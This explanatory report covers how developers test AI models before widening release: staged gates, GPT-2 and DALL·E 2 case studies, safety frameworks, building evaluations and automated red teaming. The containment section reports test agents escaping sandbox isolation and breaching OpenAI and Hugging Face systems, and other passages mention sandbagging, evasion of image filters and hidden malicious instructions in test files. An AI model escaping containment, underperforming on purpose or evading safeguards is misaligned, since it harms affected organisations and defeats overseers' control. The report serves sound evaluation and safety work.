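# Automated and manual risk testing before an AI model is released more widely

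## The decision to widen access and the two kinds of testing behind it

Companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) models usually give a new model to their own staff first, then to a few invited testers, then to selected customers, and later, if at all, to the general public. Along the way, they test the model for particular dangers, including help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceptive images and text, and bias against groups of people. The tests help the developer decide whether to give more people access, a decision it makes several times for each model.

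Software can run many of these tests by itself, sending the model thousands of fixed questions and scoring the answers. Others need people, such as a security specialist who tries to get past the model's restrictions, or a biologist who reads a laboratory protocol and judges whether it would work.

### Stages and gates

Release scope means who can use a model, through which product, with which tools and under which safeguards. A developer can widen it without adding users, for example by giving a chatbot the ability to run code, which lets the same people do more. For this reason, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommended practices from Partnership on AI, asks developers to go through its recommendations again after any significant update, such as adding video to a text-only model or connecting a model to a live database.

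A stage is one step in widening the release scope. A gate is the decision between two stages, together with the evidence the developer requires before moving to the next stage. Employees typically use the model first. Vetted testers come next, often outside specialists whose job is to find faults, followed by trusted partners, who use the model for real work and report back. Paying users then get access through a product or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Many developers skip or merge stages, and many never publish weights.

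At every stage up to general release, the model runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can watch how people use it, tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights has a working copy, which they can train until it no longer refuses anything and pass on to others. Partnership on AI notes that once the weights are released, the original developer effectively cannot shut down the systems that others build on them. Its guidance therefore recommends that developers first try to undo their own safety features, for instance through further training. Testing only the model as released would miss the modified version that a hostile user might run.

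A model can also reach the last stage without its developer deciding to release it. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Automated and manual evaluation

An automated evaluation is a repeatable test in which software supplies the tasks and scores the results. A manual evaluation is a test in which people devise the attempts, judge the results or take part as subjects. Many tests combine the two. Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, and it can use either method or both. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks written by hand, attacks generated by AI models or templates, and combinations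 in which software expands an initial set of human-written prompts.

The advantages of automated testing are mostly practical. Once someone has built a test, running it again takes little effort, so the developer can repeat it on every new version, compare the scores and cover far more topics than any team of people could. But an automated test finds only what its author thought to look for. When outside testers tried the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Probably nobody would have written a test for that in advance. Ahmad and colleagues consider human testers most useful in situations like this, where no reliable benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) exists and nobody yet has enough experience with the system to know what a good one would measure. They expect benchmarks to become more robust over time, which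 would shift some of the work to software.

People can also judge what an output would mean outside the test. OpenAI had scientists assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. A program that looks for the right terms could easily misjudge this.

Human testers have blind spots too. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its choice of red teamers had introduced biases and probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks, and that their work was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), which covers image generators, says that purely human red teaming has limited coverage and that purely automated red teaming is narrow. It proposes having a language model expand prompts that people wrote. This method produced consistent and varied attacks, but the paper adds that no single approach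 can capture every harm.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Both kinds of evaluation can measure capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. A capability is something a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. A tendency is what the model does in ordinary use, and how often. A safeguard is anything that stops a capability from causing harm, such as trained refusals, classifiers (programs that sort requests or outputs into permitted and forbidden), monitoring or restricted access.

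To measure a model's capability to write malicious software, a tester removes its refusals and checks whether it can write a working attack on a known flaw. To measure tendency, the tester gives it everyday programming jobs and counts how often it leaves security holes in the code. To measure the safeguards, the tester attacks the finished product with disguised requests and counts how many succeed. The three results can differ widely. A very capable model may be fit for wide hosted release if its safeguards are strong, and testers learn little from a series of refusals about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

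Either method suits any of these measurements. For GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI measured refusals and accuracy with purpose-built tests and also asked outside experts to attack the system, according to OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*. The version of the model under test matters more than the method. Testing an early version without safeguards shows the underlying risk, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that a model is harder to use before the later training that makes it follow instructions well, and testers may not see everything it can do. The finished product has all its protections, but the public may already have it by the time it is tested. GPT-4's expert testers had both early versions and versions with safeguards still in development.

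Safeguards also come in layers, so testing only one layer does not measure the protection as a whole. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, OpenAI separately checks the written request, any uploaded picture and the finished image.

### GPT-2 in 2019

Developers now also use staged release for models with dangerous cyber capabilities, but the early examples were text and image models. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues a passage from its opening words. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published only the smallest at first because of concerns about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and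 the largest in November.

Each of these steps released downloadable weights, which OpenAI could not take back. It staged the release by model size, giving the public a small version while four research organisations studied larger ones under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) interprets the delay as meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

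Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University ran the main manual evaluation. They showed people news stories that GPT-2 had written and a person had hand-picked. In one group, 72% of readers found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious. In a second study, a script that removed outputs with obvious faults replaced the hand-picking, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Respondents rated clarity, accuracy and believability, and the combined credibility scores, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. Respondents often noticed errors and explained them away, so a program that only counted factual mistakes would have misjudged how persuasive the text was.

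OpenAI took the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the largest model. The argument has some force, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public and the new one added little. But it compares each model only with the one before, not with a fixed limit, so a series of small gains could add up to a large one without giving the developer a reason to stop. The larger jump, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had already released.

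The automated tests measured whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing, which would serve as a safeguard outside the model. A simple classifier was right 88% of the time on the smallest model and 74% on the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger detector reached about 95%. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If errors are equally common on human and machine text, a platform that checks a million human posts would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them at 95% accuracy and about 1,000 at 99.9%.

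Even the good scores depended on how the text was generated. A model can use several methods to pick each next word from its probabilities, and a detector that scored about 99% on text from one method could drop to about 50% on text from another. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on text from nucleus sampling, the method whose output was hardest to classify, also did well on text from the other methods. They also cite Ippolito and colleagues, who found that software easily caught text from the method that people found hardest to spot. GLTR, a tool that highlights statistically suspicious words, raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. These results are direct evidence that people and software make different mistakes and that each can catch some of the other's.

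To test what further training could bring out, partners at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and obtained synthetic propaganda for each ideology. To test the model's tendencies, OpenAI's staff probed it for gender, racial and religious bias, though they called these probes incomplete. Staff also monitored public forums, where they found discussion of misuse but no strong evidence of actual misuse. They acknowledged that state-backed groups would be hard to detect.

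OpenAI did not state what test results the model needed before wider release. In August it said only that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plan. By November other organisations had released larger language models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### DALL·E 2 in 2022

OpenAI did not release the weights of DALL·E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, but let the number of users grow. In February 2022 it invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the system. One of their main suggestions, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), was to restrict the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. Ahmad and colleagues report that human attackers evaded the DALL·E systems' defences against sexual images with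 "visual synonyms", words for something that looks like the forbidden subject, and that OpenAI reinforced those defences before deployment.

The preview opened in April to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Vox put the number at about 400, counting employees and board members. OpenAI set out what it called initial findings in a document titled "Risks and Limitations". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reproduces its opening. The document's examples of bias included the model's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants, in which readers can see the bias for themselves. OpenAI also conceded there that even a harmless preview might spur others to invest in similar technology, which closing accounts would not undo. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some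 of its researchers were keen to release the model because they saw others catching up.

On 18 May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 new users a week. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, supported the decision with evidence from more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of its rules, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. Counting every flag as a violation would have overstated the violations among flagged images roughly threefold. The figures exclude unflagged violations and images that users neither downloaded nor shared, so they cannot establish how much harmful material the system produced.

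Preview users also reported biased images, and OpenAI changed how the system handled requests for a person of unspecified race or gender. OpenAI reported that after the change, users in its internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This evaluation measured a tendency manually, but the ratio alone doesn't show how common such images were before or after the change.

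On 20 July OpenAI started inviting a million people from the waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists the changes made beforehand, including more accurate filters and a block on uploads of realistic faces. The company said it was letting more people in because it had grown more confident in its safety systems, but it did not say in its May, July or September announcements what result would have stopped the next step. When it dropped the waiting list in September, more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day. If 0.05% of those images had been flagged, human reviewers would have had about 1,000 to check each day. They could have had at most about 1,500 to check during the entire preview up to mid-May.

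## Choosing which risks to test and by which method

A general-purpose model could contribute to almost any harm that involves writing, code or advice, but a developer can test thoroughly for only a few. Developers shorten the list by threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse the model, for what purpose, and which part of the job it would make easier. OpenAI, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*, says it looks for the bottlenecks that hold back different kinds of attacker and asks how much a model would help those attackers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company works on these questions with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed nonprofit.

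### Turning a worry into a testable claim

A risk such as "the model might help hackers" is too vague to test until a threat scenario specifies the attacker, the means they would use and the harm they would cause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scenario from Meta in which an attacker breaks into a corporate network that has fully updated software and multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password), then steals the company's secrets or holds the company to ransom. The attack is fully automated and costs much less than the same service on the black market.

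The team then breaks the attack into steps and looks for what the model would change. In Meta's scenario, the attacker has to get into the network, gain higher access rights, move between machines, find the valuable data and copy it out. Skilled criminals can already do each step, but the model would let someone run the whole sequence cheaply without skilled people, so the test has to measure whether it can. A trial on a purpose-built network could support or refute a claim such as "Given ordinary hacking tools and no human help, the model can complete the whole attack on a network defended to this standard, for less than the black-market price."

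Testing a single ingredient of the attack gives weaker evidence. Meta's example is skill at capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into prepared systems to find hidden text. A model that fails these despite serious efforts to get its best performance probably can't carry out the full attack, but one that succeeds may still fail on a real network, which nobody has set up to be solvable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly cautions that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but a high score on them does not establish it.

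Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assesses whether a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and has specialists write questions about each stage, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. But exam questions alone cannot prove that a model gives meaningful help, because that requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

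The claim also doesn't specify what share of novices the model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that it could be 0.01% or all of them. Anyone designing an experiment has to settle this first, because no trial of realistic size could detect help that changed the outcome for only one novice in ten thousand.

### The risks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic select

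OpenAI gives a risk its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at that scale or cost, with existing tools. Finally, people must feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to repair it.

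Three risk categories met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI put five others in a second group for further study: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI said it moved nuclear weapons there because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it cannot study the risk fully outside a classified setting.

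OpenAI removed persuasion altogether, saying that it did not fit the criteria, but did not say which criterion it failed. The most likely is the last, since political influence usually builds slowly and others can respond to it. Bias and most abusive text also fall outside the three categories, and OpenAI handles them through its other safety work.

A year later the company published a second list in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it says explains how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The second list covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It also sets a much lower threshold for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Manipulation is back on a list, though OpenAI calls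 its approach to it exploratory and has set no risk levels for it.

Of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Google DeepMind covered all four of cyber offence, unconventional weapons, harmful manipulation and automated machine-learning research. It also considers whether a model could use its reasoning to get around human oversight, but describes its thresholds for that risk as illustrative. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set thresholds for unconventional weapons and automated AI research, and kept cyber operations under investigation without a formal threshold. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

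The companies' 2025 documents agree on biological weapons and automated AI research, and differ most on manipulation. They differ partly because they define severe harm differently. A developer that counts only disasters on the scale of a pandemic will test for fewer risks than one that also counts a rigged election.

### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI divides its capability tests into two kinds. Scalable evaluations are automated tests of proxies, which are abilities that stand in for the dangerous one. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Deep dives are slower investigations that check the automated results. They can include attacks by human experts, consultations, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

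According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A laboratory study that takes months cannot keep up, so OpenAI runs the automated suite on every model the framework covers and uses experts to make sure the suite measures the right things.

The arrangement works only if the automated tests rarely miss a dangerous model. An internal group of senior staff reads the test results and may ask for a deep dive. If no score has crossed its indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action. If deep dives happen only after an alarm, they will expose false alarms but cannot reveal a dangerous model that the automated tests missed. OpenAI does mention periodic deep dives to validate the suite, but does not say there how often it will run them. Other companies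 have been more specific. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with scheduling its evaluations by both elapsed time and increases in computing power, and Naver, a South Korean company, with testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. OpenAI could close much of the gap by running deep dives on a fixed schedule and including some models that scored low.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

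In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework for two reasons. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the higher of the framework's two levels.

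In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at that level, but still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November.

Its practice has since changed. The August announcement extends monitoring and demands for evidence of good behaviour further into training, though it names no new category of risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users. It also mentions safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The main consequence for a team planning tests is that it has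 to run some of them much earlier, because a test just before public release comes too late for a model that could do damage during training.

### Matching the method to the risk

OpenAI's division applies to whole categories of risk, but a team also has to choose a method for each claim it tests. The table extends the same reasoning to that choice.

| Question | Favours automated | Favours manual | How to combine them |
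|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rule score success? | A program can check the result, such as a file retrieved from a locked system | A specialist must judge whether an answer would work | Software scores clear cases and people judge the rest |
| How rare is the failure? | It appears by chance, once in thousands of attempts | It appears when a skilled person adapts to the model's answers | People find a weakness and software measures how often it works |
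| How severe is it? | The developer can correct a single failure | A single failure could kill many people | Software looks for reasons to rule the danger out, and experts examine what remains |
| Do physical work or human reactions matter? | Everything happens on a computer | The harm depends on laboratory skill or on what people come to believe | Software screens models before a trial with participants |
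| How new is the risk? | Past failures supply examples | Nobody yet knows what to look for | Each discovery becomes a regression test, rerun on every version |
| How often must the test run? | On every version | At a few major releases | Frequent automated runs, with experts at fixed intervals |
| What does it cost? | Building the test is expensive but repeating it is cheap | Every repetition needs people's time | The team saves expert time for severe or uncertain results |

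When the answers conflict, severity should usually count most. A test that needs few resources is a poor choice if it wrongly clears a model that can help someone make a weapon.

Testers can easily underestimate how many attempts they need to find a rare failure. If a model fails at random once in 10,000 requests, a team needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A hundred people making 20 attempts each would have only about an 18% chance. But a determined attacker doesn't choose requests at random, and in an afternoon a skilled tester may find a weakness that a large set of fixed prompts never triggers.

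Disallowed text, such as threats or sexual content that the developer's rules forbid, is the risk best suited to automated testing. Software can score most answers, the developer knows many of the ways a model fails, and the test has to run on every version. A single bad answer usually does limited harm, but at a million requests a day, a rate of one in 10,000 produces a hundred bad answers daily. People should still check a sample of the scores and look for new disguises, such as the "visual synonyms" that testers used against DALL·E. Once a person finds such a trick, software can keep testing for it.

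Cyber exploitation also gives clear results, since an attack on a test system either works or it doesn't. A team can automate most of the work even though the possible harm is severe, but experts have to decide what the results mean. OpenAI sets its lower cyber threshold at automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or at automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" weaknesses, and a specialist has to judge whether the test system fits either description. Another problem, raised in the critique of the framework, is that a model might greatly help human attackers before it can automate an attack. A test of the model working alone would miss this, so the team also needs to watch skilled people using it. A cyber test requires containment as well, because a capable model may attack real systems during the test.

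For biological assistance, software can score a model's answers to questions about pathogens and laboratory methods, which is enough to clear a weak model. It cannot show that a novice would succeed in the laboratory, because that depends on physical skill and on whether people recognise the model's mistakes. The sensible order is to run the automated questions first, then ask biologists to examine the answers of any model that does well. If doubt remains, the team can hold an uplift trial, in which some people work with the model and others without it. If the team cannot resolve the doubt in time, it can treat the model as having crossed the risk threshold. OpenAI says it has done this when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence.

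Persuasion is the hardest of the four to test automatically, because success means changing someone's mind. A model grader can estimate how convincing a text looks, but it might not predict that readers will excuse errors, as GPT-2's readers often did. Measuring the effect before release therefore requires human participants. OpenAI argues instead that monitoring after release is often the better answer to manipulation. Monitoring can reveal a coordinated campaign that no experiment would reproduce, but a developer watching its own service sees the messages people generate and usually learns little about the readers who receive them elsewhere. A small trial before release would at least show whether the new model is more persuasive than the last.

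### Risks that the selection misses

One objection to a short list of risks is that a developer will find only what it looks for. Stelling and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In December 2025 they scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best available provision for every criterion would have scored 54%.

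No company scored above 10% on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk or on using red teamers' discoveries to update its threat scenarios. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways.

The overall percentages call for some caution because the study covers only what companies promise in these documents. It may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that breaks its promises. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark is deliberately ambitious. All the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. The near-zero scores on unknown risks are more reliable, because they reflect the absence of any clear commitment and depend little on fine distinctions between scores.

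Open-ended testing, which caught GPT-4o's voice imitation, is more useful than adding a category for unknown risks, which would not solve the problem. OpenAI's earlier framework had such a category, called "unknown unknowns". According to the critique of the 2025 version, the category never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it, so its removal was welcome. A developer can reserve part of its expert testing for work with no assigned category, and require the team to reconsider the list of risks when that work finds something.

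OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can be measured, which creates a different gap. This requirement keeps the company from relying on meaningless scores, but a risk that nobody can measure yet can still be serious. OpenAI keeps such risks in view as research categories, but it commits to measuring only the tracked categories at each covered release.

A developer can also identify a relevant risk but look for it at the wrong time. OpenAI already listed cybersecurity as a risk when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

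Variants of a model raise a similar difficulty. In 2026 critics complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. The wording of OpenAI's 2025 framework is open to dispute. OpenAI commits to testing every frontier model it plans to release and to publishing results for "major deployments". The framework covers incremental updates only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly, and an internal group decides unclear cases. OpenAI also says that it tests models at their most capable settings, so earlier results might apply to a variant that differs only in its settings. Outsiders can check whether they do only if OpenAI publishes which tests it repeated for each variant and which results it carried over.

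## Building an automated risk evaluation

Once a team has chosen a threat and decided that software can test for it, the team has to build the test. It first defines the exact claim to test, then develops the tasks, the environment in which the model attempts them, the elicitation (the effort to bring out the most a model can do), the scorer and the metric, and finally stores a version for later reruns. Early mistakes matter most, because a scorer can't correct for tasks that measure the wrong ability.

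Official guidance is recent and has gaps. In its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments on draft advice until 31 March 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, later published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guide assumes that evaluators will use existing tests and does not cover refusal or agent tests, so the practical detail on those has to come from people who have built them.

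### The claim and the tasks

The evaluation tests a claim drawn from the threat scenario. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to state what their definition of the ability excludes before they choose tasks, and to measure the parts of the ability separately. For example, a model may be good at finding a software flaw but bad at writing code that exploits it.

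The Network also warns that evaluators who decide to automate tend to test whatever a machine can score. A team that wants to know whether a model can fix a failed experiment may instead test whether it can name the chemicals, because each of those questions has one right answer.

A team can write its own tasks, adapt published ones or have a model generate them. Original tasks take longer to write, but models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out work in several steps), has 300 tasks, 250 of them written from scratch. The other 50 are adaptations, which saved less work than one might expect because each needed a newly built environment.

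For *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, the team first outlines each scenario and discards the weak ones, because programming a task takes far more work than designing it. A scenario has to resemble something a software engineer might face and contain nothing unnecessary, so that reviewers can follow it. It must also end in a result that a program can check.

The remaining rule, which is easy to overlook, is that the agent must be unable to finish the task without encountering the risky material. If a test checks whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a file, an agent that never opens the file will pass, even though it never had to resist the instruction.

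The number of tasks limits how precise the result can be. If a model answers half of 50 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 400 questions it is about 5 points. A team that plans to act on a 5-point rise between versions therefore can't use the smaller set.

Someone other than the author should check every task. In *Claw-Eval*, a second author looks for errors and for clues that give away the answer, and the team then tries the task on several leading models to check that it is neither trivial nor practically impossible. A test for dangerous abilities should include some tasks that current models fail, or it will soon be too easy to measure further progress. But a person should have solved each of those tasks, because otherwise it is unclear whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because the task is broken.

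### Environment and elicitation

The environment is everything around the model during the test, including its standing instructions, tools, files, network access and time limit. If the test is a list of questions, the environment is little more than a program that sends them, but testing an agent may require a set of simulated computers. Faults in the environment are dangerous because they usually lower the model's score. If a tool crashes halfway through an attack, for example, the model fails and appears safe.

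The simplest precaution is to run a known solution through the environment before any model tries it. People should also inspect the environment. For *ToolHazard* (2026), a security test for agents, three master's students in computer science separately reviewed 28 environments and 92 candidate tasks. All the environments passed, and the students judged more than 99% of the tasks solvable. Removing invalid and ambiguous tasks left 87.

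Elicitation can mean trying different prompts, giving the model more time or better tools, running several copies together, or training it further on the skill being tested. How much elicitation a test needs depends on the attacker in the threat scenario. A test meant to represent a lone amateur needs good prompts and ordinary tools, while one meant to represent a state needs considerably more. Stelling and colleagues gave one company 75% on this point because its framework ties elicitation effort to the attackers' resources, but not full marks because the framework doesn't specify those resources or how much computing power goes into further training.

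Teams most often adjust their prompts too little, and then conclude that the model is incapable when the prompt was unhelpful. They can also adjust prompts too much by tuning them on the tasks used for the final score. The score then measures how well the prompts fit those tasks. Using separate tasks for adjustment and scoring avoids this.

Elicitation also complicates comparisons between models. The International Network recommends keeping the scoring constant in all cases but letting the prompts differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

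### Scorer, metric and stored version

The scorer can be a fixed rule, a classifier or a model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. A fixed rule is preferable when it is sufficient, such as code that searches an answer for social security numbers. Model graders can handle open-ended answers, but they make mistakes, so people need to score a sample of the same answers and compare the results.

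The scorer should judge an agent by what happened and ignore what the agent said about it. An agent that says it will not send a confidential file, then sends it, has failed. *Workerville* (2026), which tests groups of agents in a simulated organisation, requires reviewers to confirm that recorded messages, tool results or changed files are enough to tell success from failure. Programs can judge this kind of evidence well. In *ToolHazard*, automatic checks of the final state agreed with human judgement more than 95% of the time.

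The metric combines individual scores into a number that people can act on, but an average often hides the relevant risk. If a model succeeds at an attack in 10% of attempts, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. When a capability needs to work only once, the team should report the chance of success within the number of attempts an attacker could make. The average is usually a better measure of ordinary nuisances, such as rude replies.

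A score also measures performance only on the tasks in the set, but the claim is usually about a wider class of tasks. NIST researchers tested 22 AI models on three popular benchmarks to show how statistical models can estimate performance across that wider class. Their method also estimates how hard each item is, which helps a team spot questions that all the AI models get right or all get wrong.

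Finally, the team stores everything it needs to repeat the run: the tasks, the settings, the exact versions of the model and grader, and all the raw answers. Many teams keep only the score, so if they later improve the grader, they can't tell whether a change in the score came from the model or from the grading. A team that has kept the old answers can grade them again with the improved grader and compare the old and new results on the same basis.

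### Question sets, refusal pairs and agent tasks

A question set measures knowledge and reasoning with little effort. Multiple-choice questions can be scored without judgement, but a model that knows nothing will get about 25% when there are four options, and a capable model can sometimes eliminate the wrong answers without knowing the right one. Asking for written answers avoids both problems but requires a grader. Either format can help show that a weak model doesn't pose a risk but, as with the biology questions, a high score doesn't prove that a person could use the answers.

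A refusal test measures a safeguard by pairing each prompt the model should refuse with a harmless one on the same subject that it should answer. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), an automated red-teaming system from Microsoft Research, counts needless refusals as failures. In tests derived from standard sets of harmful requests, failure rates were high for needless refusal and among the lowest for direct attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions.

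Testing with harmless prompts can also reveal that a model produces sexualised images nobody requested. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes innocent requests, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic, that could lead early versions of the image generator to do this. At launch, 0.7% of the prompts in a set designed to provoke such images still produced them. OpenAI doesn't give the earlier figure, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards reduced it.

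An agent task gives the model a job in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, and a program then checks the result, such as whether a file was copied. Because the program checks whether the job was done, this is the most direct automated evidence that a model can do something. The same design can measure the model's tendency to cause harm if the job is innocent but offers a harmful shortcut. It provides weaker evidence of what the model could do with a person's help, and it covers only systems like those in the sandbox.

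### Containing the test

A test for dangerous abilities can cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents escaped their isolation during the testing and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

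OpenAI has since promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the models' reasoning. It did not immediately recognise that its own agents were involved, which is a good reason to watch such a test while it is running and to give someone the authority to stop it. The team should also treat every service the sandbox shares with other systems as part of the boundary, and try to breach that boundary before running a capable model in the sandbox.

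Where possible, the dangerous tools should be imitations. Zhang and colleagues give agents mock versions of email, databases, web access and the command line, which record each request and return a prepared reply, so nothing reaches a real network or mailbox. This works well for testing whether an agent would misuse a tool, but it can't establish whether an attack on real software would succeed. Testing that ability requires real software on a closed network, with much stronger isolation.

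The choice of tasks also affects containment. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks as they put in more effort. Designers can reduce the pressure to take risks by removing tasks that nobody has solved, limiting how much effort a model may put in, and accepting "I could not solve this" as a valid way to finish.

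### Automated red teaming

In automated red teaming, an attacking model writes most of the tasks while the test runs. A program sends each task to the target model, and a scorer judges the answer. The attacking model then revises the task or tries something else, and the cycle continues until the budget runs out.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, tested on a chatbot built from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also served as the attacker, writing half a million questions from a one-line prompt. A smaller model trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%).

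The researchers then used the successful questions to produce more like them. Their most aggressive method was reinforcement learning, in which they rewarded the attacking model whenever it drew an offensive reply. More than 40% of its questions then succeeded, but 78% of them contained the same word, because the model had found one weakness and used it repeatedly. The questions were much less varied than the original half million, so a team that looked only at the success rate would have wrongly thought this was by far the best test.

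Perez and colleagues also compared the machine-written questions with those of paid human attackers. The human questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the basic machine-written questions and at most 19% for those generated with reinforcement learning. People apparently tended to provoke the chatbot, while the machine produced more inoffensive questions that still led to offensive replies. The researchers concluded that the methods find different failures and should be used together.

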